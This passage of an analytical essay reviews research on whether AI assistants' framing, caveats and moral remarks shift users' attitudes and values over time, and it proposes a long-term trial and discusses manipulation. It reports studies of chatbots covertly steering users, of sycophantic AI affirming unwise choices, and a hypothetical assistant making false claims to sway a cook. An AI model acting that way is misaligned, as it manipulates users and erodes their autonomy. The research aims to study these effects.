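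The same analysis weakens the claim that the effect lasted. By the two-week follow-up, high control ratings had fallen significantly without any persuasion, while the high ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between them had narrowed. Teng and colleagues take the stability of the lowered ratings as a sign of lasting persuasion. But the supplementary analysis lacks the crucial comparison of original ratings with those at follow-up, for persuaded and unpersuaded acts that started on the same side of the scale. It only compares the original ratings with the immediate ones, and the immediate ones with the follow-up.

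The paper's claim that the effect grew stronger over two weeks has even less support. In the main analysis, the average rating for acts that the chatbot had pushed up rose from 3.19 to 4.44 right after the conversation and 4.67 at follow-up. The average for acts that it had pushed down fell from 7.49 to 7.10 and then 6.97. Neither change between the conversation and the follow-up was statistically significant. The reported values of d rose over that period, but this is not evidence of growth when the ratings hadn't reliably changed.

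Another difficulty is that people in the control condition talked about something other than the act they had rated. Thinking about an act for five minutes might make anyone's judgement more moderate, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. A control chatbot that discussed the act without taking a side would have shown whether thinking about the act was enough to produce the change. The experiment is decent evidence that a persuasive conversation can change someone's rating of an act on the same day, but weak evidence of any lasting change.

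### Summaries, frames and debates

AI summaries can influence users without a conversation. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on debated health issues. Some pages included an AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that stressed either benefits or harms. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits became more favourable (d = 0.25) and those who read about harms became less favourable (d = 0.27). Reading a summary had about as much effect on attitudes as writing a post with the assistant of Jakesch and colleagues.

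Summaries about harms also changed what people said they would do (d = 0.21) and which policies they supported (d = 0.23). Summaries about benefits had no significant effect on either, but the difference between the two kinds of summary was not itself significant. A summary of harms resembles a safety warning, so warnings may have more effect than the research on nudges suggests. However, Xu and colleagues measured intentions, whereas the nudge studies measured behaviour.

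Putting the summary at the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support. Since caveats often come at the end of an answer, this suggests that they have less influence than the opening. Summaries about benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the issue or trusted AI more.

These summaries differed in content as well as tone. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of framing in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots, all of which drew on the same budget facts. One was neutral, and the other two framed the facts to favour lower or higher spending. People's preferences moved in the direction of the framing they saw. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to the cookbook that ranks ways of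 killing a lobster by how humane they are, except that the researchers instructed the chatbots to steer people.

Some participants moved away from the chatbot's position. According to Wise and colleagues, a third of conservatives did so with the chatbot that favoured lower spending, as did more than half of liberals with the one that favoured higher spending. They call this a backfire effect, which would be reactance or something like it. But some people will change a rating for no particular reason, so the figures mean little unless fewer people hardened their views after talking to the neutral chatbot. The researchers also excluded 178 of the 514 people they recruited, including those who stopped before six exchanges. If annoyed people were more likely to quit, the results could understate resistance.

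In at least one experiment, a long debate with a chatbot changed opinions only slightly more than reading an opposing statement did. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had people debate an everyday controversy for at least ten minutes with a chatbot that started on the opposite side. Some chatbots also had information about the participant's background and general opinions. A control group read an opposing statement and could search the web. On a 5-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one. Neither chatbot's result differed significantly from the control group's.

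The experiment shows that ten minutes of debate shifted participants' positions little more than a page of text did. It doesn't show that chatbots have no influence, because the control group also read an opposing argument. The averages also count movement in either direction, so they don't distinguish participants who hardened their positions from those who gave way. On personalisation, a much larger project supports a similar conclusion. Wise and colleagues summarise *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) as finding that persuasiveness depends more on how developers train and instruct a model than on tailoring it to the user.

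The chatbots moved towards the humans, by 1.2 points for the standard version and almost 1.5 for the personalised one. This complicates the wider argument about values, because an assistant that yields whenever a user objects will not consistently favour one side with users who disagree, though it may with those who say nothing.

### An assistant with no assigned side

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers chose the assistant's side. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to premise 2 because it included an assistant with no assigned side. The researchers asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Most then talked about it aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. For some, the researchers told the model to maintain that feminism has gone too far,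 for others that it has not gone far enough, and for the rest they gave it no position. The model's other instructions only gave the topic, asked it to keep the conversation going and limited the length of its replies. A control group recorded their own views without talking to the model.

| Instructions to the model | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
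| No position | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |
| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" |

All three shifts were statistically significant. The assistant with no assigned position moved people more than a third as far as the one that had to argue for the same side, and the effect was stronger among people who initially disagreed.

Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or approve of users more than is warranted, doesn't explain this. The researchers found it in 98 percent of the conversations in which the model had no position. A model that only flattered people should have left the views of feminists and their critics unchanged or pushed them further apart. Sycophancy was associated with a more pleasant conversation and a feeling of agreement, but not with a change of opinion. An assistant can apparently agree with everything a user says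 and still shift the user's views through the examples it gives.

The experiment is limited to one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and it measured opinion with a single question right afterwards. Frantzi and colleagues point out that widely accepted arguments for one side may be easier to find. Participants may also have felt that approving of feminism was the respectable answer. The experiment had no comparison group that talked with a well-informed human who took no side. If that group's opinions had moved just as far, the cause would be the discussion rather than anything peculiar to the assistant.

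Even so, this is evidence that premises 1 and 2 can both hold for a nearly ordinary assistant, because nobody told the model to favour a side and people moved towards the side it seemed to favour by default.

### How a routine caveat compares

A caveat or an unrequested moral remark differs from the treatments in these experiments in several ways.

| | Strength of the lean | Length of exposure | Does the user write the view out? | What researchers measured |
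|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Strong | About six minutes | Often | Attitude |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Strong | One short essay | Often | Attitude |
| Orchinik and Rand | Strong, told to persuade | At least three exchanges | No | Attitude |
| Lyu and colleagues | Strong | About 49 exchanges | No, but users discuss it | Weight on rules and outcomes; views on policies |
| Teng and colleagues | Strong but disguised | Four five-minute talks | No, but users discuss it | Attitudes to acts |
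| Xu and colleagues | One-sided summary | One page | No | Attitude, intentions |
| Wise and colleagues | Same facts, slanted frame | At least six exchanges | No | Attitude |
| Jiang and colleagues | Strong at first, then weaker | At least ten minutes | No, users argue against it | Attitude |
| Frantzi and colleagues, no assigned position | Whatever the model already had | About ten minutes | No, but users discuss it | Attitude |
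| A routine caveat or moral remark | Usually weak | A sentence or two | No | – |

A caveat that leans only slightly to one side could still do harm, because an assistant with no instructions to take sides still changed people's views on feminism. A short caveat could too, since reading a single page of search results was enough to shift attitudes. Writing out a view seems to strengthen the effect, but people's views also changed when they only read or talked.

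The table leaves out a difference that may matter more. In every experiment, the contested question was the subject of the task. Participants were thinking about social media, defence spending or feminism, and the assistant's view was part of what they were considering. The cook is thinking about dinner and may barely notice the assistant's remark. None of these experiments measured the effect of such a remark. The results apply best to users who ask an assistant about the contested question itself, especially if they don't already know much about it.

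Whether these changes in attitudes extend to values is also mostly untested. Only Lyu and colleagues measured anything like a general standard, and they used the same dilemmas that people had just discussed. In the other studies, a half-point shift in someone's opinion of standardised testing doesn't show that she has come to care more about fairness or achievement.

So premise 2 is true of assistants that plainly favour one side on the question being discussed, at least for attitudes and over a short time. It is probably also true of some unmodified assistants when people discuss a contested issue with them at length. It is still a guess for passing remarks in answers about something else.

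Experiments of the usual size are too small to confirm that guess. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, a simple comparison needs about 390 people in each group, and Jakesch and colleagues had about 500. A remark with a tenth of that effect, d = 0.02, would take a hundred times as many people to detect, or about 39,000 in each group. Showing a few hundred people many such remarks over several weeks would be more practical, but the result would also depend on whether the effects of the remarks add up.

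## Whether small shifts add up over many conversations

If an assistant's remarks each shift a user's values very slightly, her values will change over the years only if those shifts last and add up, as premise 3 claims they do. That depends on how much of each shift wears off before the next one, and on whether she keeps responding in the same way. A simple model illustrates how much difference this makes, using invented numbers because nobody has measured the real ones for any assistant.

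### A model of repeated exposure

Let x be the cook's attitude to boiling lobsters alive, on a scale from 0 (no objection) to 100 (completely opposed). She starts at x0 = 50, and the assistant's answers imply a position of s = 70. Each exposure closes a fraction w of the gap between her attitude and the assistant's position, while her old view pulls back a fraction k of whatever change has built up so far:

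new x = x + w(s − x) − k(x − x0)

If w is 0.01, the first remark moves her by 0.2 points, a hundredth of the 20-point gap. As she moves, the assistant's pull gets weaker and the pull of her old view gets stronger. She stops moving when the two are equal, which happens at

x = (w·s + k·x0) / (w + k)

| Assumption | w | k | Attitude settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent of the change wears off each time | 0.01 | 0.04 | 54 |
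| 1 percent wears off each time | 0.01 | 0.01 | 60 |
| Nothing wears off | 0.01 | 0 | 70 |
| Nothing wears off, but she pays less and less attention | 0.01, shrinking by 10 percent each time | 0 | 51.9 |
| She resists | −0.01 | 0.04 | About 43 |

The first remark has the same effect in the first four rows, but the final change ranges from 1.9 to 20 points. In the fourth row, the cook gets used to the remarks, as people do to warnings, which limits the change even more than forgetting does in the first two rows. In the last row, each remark pushes her away from the assistant's position until her old view keeps her from moving further.

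It would be hard to tell from a ten-session trial whether a user will end up agreeing with the assistant or only ever move a fifth of the way toward its view. After ten exposures, the cook has moved 1.9 points if nothing wears off and 1.6 points if k is 0.04. After a hundred, she has moved 12.7 points in the first case and 4.0 in the second.

The model is a special case of one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen introduced in the 1990s to describe how opinions spread through a group. In their model, people repeatedly average the opinions of those who influence them, but remain partly attached to the opinion they started with. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) gives the equation. Each person has a susceptibility between 0 and 1. To get her next opinion, multiply the weighted average of the opinions that influence her by her susceptibility, then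 add her initial opinion multiplied by 1 minus her susceptibility. In the special case of one user and one assistant that never changes its position, k is 1 minus the user's susceptibility, so a k of 0.04 means a susceptibility of 0.96. The value of w is her susceptibility multiplied by the weight she gives the assistant.

What holds people to their old opinions is open to interpretation. The same paper mentions that outside factors which influenced the group in the past may still be affecting it. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes that the anchor need not be the person's initial opinion and could come from the media. For the cook, it might be her upbringing or a television chef who boils lobsters.

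### How quickly change wears off

Changes presumably fade with time rather than with the number of exposures, so the spacing of remarks matters. The only usable figure from an experiment with assistants comes from Lyu and colleagues, who found that the difference between groups in rule scores shrank by about two-fifths in two weeks. If it shrank by the same proportion each day, that is almost 4 percent a day.

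At that rate, a cook who got one remark about lobsters every day would settle near 54, as in the first row of the table. But the Chatbot Arena figures suggest that someone who asks ten questions a day sees an unrequested ethical remark about once every eight days. Over eight days, she would lose roughly a quarter of the accumulated change, and she would settle below 51. Those remarks would cover many subjects, so she would hear about animals even less often.

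This is a good reason to doubt that occasional moral remarks have much cumulative effect, but a weaker reason to doubt that framing does, because every answer is framed in some way and a user may see the same framing several times a day.

The daily loss of 4 percent is uncertain. It would be too low if participants remembered their earlier answers to the dilemmas. But any shift that remained after the first two weeks might have lasted for years.

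### Letters, television and news feeds

The best evidence that a slight influence can build up comes from letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. Hunt Allcott and Todd Rogers followed the recipients for several years in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (2014). After each of the first few letters, households cut their electricity use and then began to slip back, but they slipped back less as the letters continued. When the utilities stopped writing to some randomly chosen households after about two years, those households' savings shrank by only 10 to 20 percent a year. Households that still got letters continued to respond to them.

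In the model's terms, k started out large and became very small. A loss of 10 to 20 percent a year is less than 0.1 percent a day. At that rate, with one exposure a day and w = 0.01, the cook would end up at about 69. If moral remarks worked like energy letters, premise 3 would be true.

There are reasons to think they don't. The letters gave people figures about their own homes and a clear way to improve them. Turning off the lights can become a habit, and a household that buys a more efficient refrigerator keeps saving electricity without thinking about it. Neither requires anyone to care more about the environment. A remark about lobsters is less likely to start a habit, especially in someone who cooks them once a year.

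Television is a closer parallel in one respect, because nobody has to be trying to persuade the viewer. George Gerbner's cultivation theory holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it, for example as more violent than it is. Two meta-analyses, by Michael Morgan and James Shanahan in 1997 and by Erik Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan in 2021, found an average correlation of about 0.1 between viewing and such beliefs, so viewing accounts for roughly 1 percent of the variation in people's answers.

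A correlation of 0.1 is small after years of watching television several hours a day, and even this may overstate television's influence, because people who are afraid of crime may stay at home and watch more television. If small shifts generally added up without limit, heavy viewers should differ from light viewers far more than they do.

In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid a random group of regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week (*The Manifold Effects of Partisan Media on Viewers' Beliefs and Attitudes*, 2022). After a month, these viewers had changed some of their beliefs and attitudes. For instance, their support for voting by mail was about 7 percentage points higher than among viewers who had kept to their usual viewing. But when the payments stopped, most of them went back to Fox News, and the effects had largely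 disappeared within about two months.

The viewers may have returned to their earlier views because they forgot what they had seen, or because Fox News persuaded them again. If they forgot, an assistant's influence should also fade between conversations. If Fox News persuaded them, an assistant's influence could last in a user who keeps the same assistant for years, unless other people or media counter it.

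The largest experiments on social media found no shift in political attitudes that could add up over time. During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram for three months. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,000 Facebook users. The reduction had no measurable effect on any of eight preregistered attitude measures, including polarisation and ideological extremity. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranking of posts with a chronological one. Users saw quite different content and spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not significantly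 change.

These experiments are only partly relevant because they changed the mix of voices in a feed rather than adding a consistent lean to one side of an issue. Political views are also hard to change in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when people hear about it from many other sources. Views on lobsters may be easier to change because few people have firm ones. Still, giving thousands of people different content for three months is a serious test, and the results make it much less safe to assume that repeated exposure must eventually change people.

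### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued on the quiet

Kalla (2026) has since run the experiment that comes closest to testing premise 3, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The study randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and afterwards had one openly persuasive conversation.

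Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and answers to a yes-or-no question about the policy by 1 percentage point. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy, because they put people into persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on them in ordinary life.

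This result is the best single piece of evidence against the worry that small shifts add up. Unlike routine caveats, the chatbot's messages were meant to change people's minds, and they had two months to take effect. The result also fits the difference between the cook, who is thinking about dinner, and participants in the usual experiments, who are thinking about the contested question.

Kalla's study doesn't settle whether small shifts add up, partly because some participants may have met the chatbot's arguments only a few times. An economic policy may seldom come up when someone wants help with a spreadsheet, whereas a user who asks for recipes could see the same framing of meat every evening. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect probably had little time to fade before Kalla measured it.

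The estimate is imprecise. With groups of about 1,050 people, a simple comparison has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, or perhaps half that after adjusting for people's earlier answers. The true effect could be zero, or it could be more than twice the estimate.

A single figure at eight weeks also doesn't show how the effect would change later. If it kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 0.22 standard deviations after a year, just above the conventional threshold for a small effect. If it had already levelled off, it would still be 0.034. Levelling off seems more likely given how the Fox News viewers drifted back, but only repeated measurements could show it. The outcome was also an attitude to one policy, not a value.

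### What other AI trials found over days and weeks

Several trials have followed people through repeated conversations with AI. These trials were about personal advice, not caveats, but they show that some effects build up and others don't, even in the same people.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, a challenging AI that questioned them, a neutral AI or no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be acting unwisely, so that automatic approval could do some harm.

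By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale, d = 0.20). They were also relatively more inclined to take personal problems to the AI instead of to friends and family (d = 0.19). This second difference appeared early and stayed about the same for three weeks, so it seems to have levelled off. By contrast, people felt increasingly understood by the AI from session to session, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic AI. People's mood and their certainty about their own views stayed flat or fell slightly.

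The outcome nearest to a value was intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that one might be wrong. After three weeks, it did not differ between the sycophantic and neutral groups (d = 0.01), even though one might expect agreement to make people more sure of themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the effects they did find would grow or level off over months or years.

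People may also become more receptive to a model's advice over repeated conversations. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Only some of the models had information about the participant. Over the five days, people in every group came to feel closer to the model, thought it more competent and useful, and said they were more willing to take its advice. Most of these changes came with repetition and had little to do with personalisation.

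The same study gives some evidence that resistance can wear off. On the first day, people with personalised models were less willing to take advice than people with the ordinary one, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Most of this gap later closed for those whose model drew on a survey they had filled in. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people initially feel reactance towards a stranger who already knows a lot about them. But people whose model was supposed to remember earlier conversations also resisted on the first day, when there were none to remember, so the cause may have been the models' instructions. If resistance does fade, the constant resistance assumed in the last row of the table above is wrong.

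Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants what is acceptable for people to do with chatbots, the closest any of these trials came to measuring moral judgement. After five days, participants were more accepting of seeking advice from a chatbot (up 0.17 points), seeking care (0.45), seeking friendship (0.47) and sharing intimate information (0.74). Every participant talked to a chatbot, though, so there was no comparison group to test whether answering the questions twice would have produced the same changes. The changes also concern only attitudes to chatbots, and people who have just spent days confiding in one have an obvious reason to approve of doing so.

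A trial in collaboration with OpenAI shows how much the subject of the conversations matters. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or anything the person liked. Before and after the trial, they asked participants whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, a human, both or neither.

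| Conversations about | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% |

Over the same month, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. There was no group without AI, but topics were assigned at random, so the differences between the groups are still informative. A month of non-personal conversation did not change people's choice of confidant, so the change did not spread far beyond what they had talked about. This is mildly reassuring about values, because they apply across many subjects. But people who could talk about anything, as users normally can, changed almost as much as those with personal topics.

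The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because the others had missed tasks or surveys, so the results describe unusually diligent users. The trial took one measurement at the start and one at the end, so it can't show whether the change was still growing on day 28.

Temporary influence can have lasting results if people act on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about either their hobbies or a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of those who had discussed hobbies. Discussing a problem had initially left people feeling slightly worse than discussing hobbies, but this difference had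 disappeared by the follow-up.

That trial involved only one conversation, so it can't test accumulation, but it does suggest that an influence can last through the actions it leads to. Someone who leaves her job on an assistant's advice won't get it back when she stops finding the advice convincing, and working for herself may lead her to value independence more. The model leaves this out because it assumes that an influence has no further effect once it wears off.

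None of these trials used a questionnaire about people's general moral or political values, and none varied how often the assistant hedged, warned or moralised. They show that how people feel about AI and whom they confide in can change within a few weeks, but it is unknown whether their values can change that quickly.

### How often people ask for a judgement

The case that small shifts add up is stronger for judgements that people ask for. Moral advice seems to influence someone who wants it more than an unrequested remark does, so how often people ask for it matters.

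In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) sorted requests by whether the user wants the assistant to decide something for her. They say she is treating the model as an oracle when she asks for a verdict, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" If she asks instead what might make a manager's criticism fair or unfair, she can still reach the verdict herself.

They applied this to two public collections of conversations. In WildChat, which covers February 2023 to May 2024, they filtered out purely factual and creative requests. Subjective personal questions made up 18 percent of the roughly 60,000 prompts that remained. In ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026, they made up 38 percent of about 8,500 prompts. More than 90 percent of the subjective personal questions about what to believe about a person or an action asked for an interpretation or a verdict, while only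 about half of those about what to do or write left the decision to the assistant.

The 18 percent applies to a filtered set, so the share of all requests must be much lower. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that relationships and personal reflection account for only 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages. A typical user probably asks an assistant to judge something personal now and then, and a minority do it constantly.

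Cheng and colleagues also got 52 people to donate their chat histories, about 140,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose steadily over that period. Participants tended to underestimate this use, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role in which they used AI most. One was surprised to learn that AI told them what to think or do 66 percent of the time. Participants had agreed to join a study of personal AI use, and the researchers had selected them for using AI that way, so their habits are not typical.

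In an experiment with 1,015 people, AI models that leaned towards a particular perspective led to more oracle requests. An assistant that takes sides could therefore be asked for its opinion more often, which would give it more chances to influence the user. In the model, exposures would then become more frequent over time, whereas they would become less frequent if the user got bored and skipped the remarks. Nobody knows how strong this feedback is or whether it continues for years.

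### One user and a whole population

Small shifts in very many people can matter even if premise 3 is false. If Kalla's 1-percentage-point shift were real and held across an electorate of 100 million, a million people would answer differently, which could decide a close referendum.

If an assistant nudges all its users' values in the same direction, the population's average shifts, however many users there are. Nudges in random directions would cancel out in the average.

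If people use assistants with different leans, the average opinion may stay the same while groups of users move apart. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2025) analyses a similar situation, in which each person follows exactly one of two competing media outlets whose opinions never change. Suppose everyone starts at 50, half use an assistant at 70 and half use one at 30. With the numbers from the first row of the table, the first half settle at 54 and the second at 46. The average is still 50, but the two halves are now 8 points apart.

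A shared assistant, by contrast, makes people more alike. With the same numbers and an assistant whose position is 70, someone who starts at 30 settles at 38 and someone who starts at 90 settles at 86, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48. Cheng and colleagues worry that people who all consult the same few systems could end up with more uniform judgements, and that the companies behind those systems would gain a great deal of influence. A survey that tracked only the average opinion could miss this convergence.

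Whether small shifts add up in one person may also be connected to whether they add up in a population. So far, the cook's own old view has limited her drift. Suppose instead that her friends' opinions limit it, and that they all use the same assistant. Her friends' opinions then drift too, and in the model the whole group eventually reaches 70, however strongly the friends influence one another. This calculation isn't evidence, and real friends have other sources of opinion. But television researchers have made a similar point for decades. Light viewers live among heavy viewers, so comparing the two groups may understate television's effect on both.

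### The trial nobody has run

To test premise 3 for routine caveats, researchers would have to randomly give some users the caveats and others not, for months, and see whether their values diverge. This looks feasible, since Zhao and colleagues persuaded 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, which is much more to ask than accepting slightly different answers. The two-week break reduced loneliness a little, and the reduction persisted two weeks after people had gone back to AI. The trial shows that researchers can randomise everyday use and track what happens afterwards, though it did not concern values.

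In the missing trial, people would use an assistant for their ordinary tasks for six months. One group would get its usual answers. For the other, a second model would first remove hedges, routine referrals and unrequested moral remarks. Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral AI similarly, using a second model to remove affirming language. Warnings of serious danger would have to stay in both versions to protect participants. Ideally, separate groups would get answers with only the hedges or only the moral remarks removed, because the two probably have different effects.

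Framing would be harder to study this way because every answer has some framing. A second model can delete the sentence calling live boiling cruel, but it can only replace one framing with another, so researchers would need to compare two specified framings, such as recipes that rank methods by humaneness and recipes that rank them by ease.

They would measure several things before the start and every month after that:

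- attitudes to the acts that the remarks concern, such as boiling lobsters alive
- what participants think other people approve of
- general values, with a questionnaire such as Schwartz's
- choices that the assistant never mentioned, such as which eggs people buy

Participants should answer some days after their last relevant conversation, so that their answers don't just reflect what is fresh in their minds. Asking about animals every month could itself make people think about animals, so it would be sensible to give each person only some of the surveys. The researchers should also record how many caveats and remarks each person saw. Otherwise, if people's answers didn't change, the researchers wouldn't know whether the remarks had no effect or had hardly ever appeared.

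Monthly measurements would show whether any difference between the groups grew, levelled off or shrank. After three months, the researchers could switch a random half of the first group to the stripped answers, just as the utilities stopped sending energy letters. The speed at which those people drifted back would give the first direct estimate of k. The researchers could also check how much participants' answers varied within each group, since an average can hide movements in opposite directions.

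To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.05, the trial would need about 6,300 people in each group. For an effect as small as Kalla's 0.034, it would need about 13,600. Measuring people's values at the start would reduce the number needed, because the analysis could adjust for existing differences. If starting and final scores correlated at 0.7, about 3,200 people per group would be enough for d = 0.05. If 30 percent dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,600 per group to finish with 3,200.

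A d of 0.05 is one point on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation is 20. Few people would care about a change that small in their own values. But a difference of that size would be good evidence for premise 3 if it were still growing after six months, and good evidence against it if it appeared in the first month and then stayed flat.

The question the trial answers depends on its comparison group. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin, 2026) argues that anyone measuring the harm of chatbots must compare them with whatever they replace. Comparing an assistant with and without caveats would show what the caveats do, but not whether people's values would have changed less without an assistant, since they might otherwise have asked a relative with strong opinions. Testing that would require a group that used no assistant, which would be hard to maintain for six months.

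Even a well-run trial of this kind would miss influence that spreads between people, because participants in both groups would have friends, colleagues and newspapers that use ordinary assistants with the usual caveats. Researchers could reduce the problem by assigning whole workplaces or universities to one version or the other. That would require many more participants, because people who work or study together tend to be alike already.

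## When unintended influence on values is objectionable

Suppose someone ran the six-month trial and found that routine moral remarks had made people care slightly more about animals. Some would call that a harm, others moral progress. Knowing the size of the change wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because whether a change in someone's values is objectionable depends partly on how it came about. According to Premise 4, changing people's values is objectionable when they didn't ask for it and don't notice it. Experiments can show how often those conditions hold, but they can't confirm the premise.

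### Informing, persuading, nudging and manipulating

There are at least four ways an assistant could lead the cook to split the lobster with a knife instead of boiling it. It could inform her that boiling may take minutes to kill a lobster and splitting takes seconds. It could persuade her by arguing that it is wrong to cause pain for no benefit, and that splitting the lobster gives her the same dinner. It could nudge her by using splitting as the method in the recipe and mentioning boiling only at the end. Or it could manipulate her by claiming, with no idea whether it is true, that her guests would be disgusted if they knew she had boiled it alive.

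Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups. In the first, manipulation bypasses people's reasoning, often by being hidden. In the second, it is trickery, which can create false beliefs, give people unsuitable emotions or misdirect their attention. In the third, it is pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging.

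A cook can read the remark "Boiling a lobster alive is cruel" in a recipe, so it isn't hidden. It is trickery only if it exaggerates what anyone knows about lobsters. A single remark puts little pressure on her, but the same remark in every recipe would start to resemble nagging. The influence of ranking cooking methods by humaneness is easier to miss, since she may never think of other ways to rank them. Even accurate facts can raise this worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nutrition labels might subtly lead people to choose food for their health instead of its taste.

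*Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, by Collins, quotes a 2010 article by the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who care most about whether people keep control of their own evaluations. Hausman and Welch find nudges "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that nudges weaken that control, even when the aim is to benefit people. They compare a driver who unhappily wears a seat belt because the law requires it with an imaginary man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver has fewer options, but she has still made a choice. By this standard, a refusal could be less intrusive than a slanted recipe, because the user knows what she didn't get and can judge the refusal for herself.

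Thaler and Sunstein's test is whether people end up better off "as judged by themselves", and Sunstein repeats it in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*. The test works well for the advice to use long tongs, since the cook already wants to avoid burns, but much less well for values. Sunstein (2024) separates cases where people have clear preferences in advance, cases where they lack self-control, and cases where their preferences depend on the nudge. In the last kind, people might be equally content with either of two outcomes, so we can't use their own judgement to choose between them. He suggests looking directly at their welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice.

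Influence on values nearly always creates this problem. A cook whose assistant has made her care more about animals will probably think she has improved, but she might be just as pleased if it had made her care less, because she might then see her earlier concern as excessive. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, doubts that the test works even in easier cases, because behavioural economics has found that people lack a stable ranking of their options against which to judge a nudge.

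### Manipulation without a manipulator

An assistant's answers can lean toward concern for lobsters even though nobody at the company wants users to care more about them. The lean may be a side effect of training the assistant to avoid harm and to give answers that people rate highly.

Some philosophers think people can manipulate others without consciously intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means, and may be unaware of having that aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who makes relatives who neglect her feel guilty by sending them extravagant gifts, though she never consciously meant to. But Joan seems to have a motive she won't admit to, while a company may have no motive at all concerning lobsters.

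Michael Klenk's account fits better. He thinks people manipulate others when they influence them without caring whether their method shows them any good reasons. The encyclopedia applies a similar idea to an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps whichever sells more. The algorithm might arrive at tricks that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One option is to call the algorithm manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent this.

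I think negligence is the better word for most unintended leans, because it raises questions we can answer: whether the company could have foreseen the lean, how much harm it might do, and how easily the company could have reduced it. A company could plausibly plead ignorance in 2022, but that is harder now that Frantzi and colleagues have found that GPT-4o moved people's views on feminism when it had not been assigned a position. If a company learns of a lean in its own assistant and leaves it there, it has decided to keep the lean, even if the lean was originally unintended.

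The company can't excuse every influence its assistant has by replying that all answers influence people somehow. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers. If he uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, he isn't excused because some bumping was inevitable. His accidental bumps are excused, though, and an unknown lean in an assistant is more like one of those.

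We may not need to decide which influences count as manipulation. The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, it is more useful to identify the feature that bothers people and ask whether it is really a problem.

### Four complaints

Premise 4 combines several features of this kind:

1. The user didn't ask for the influence.
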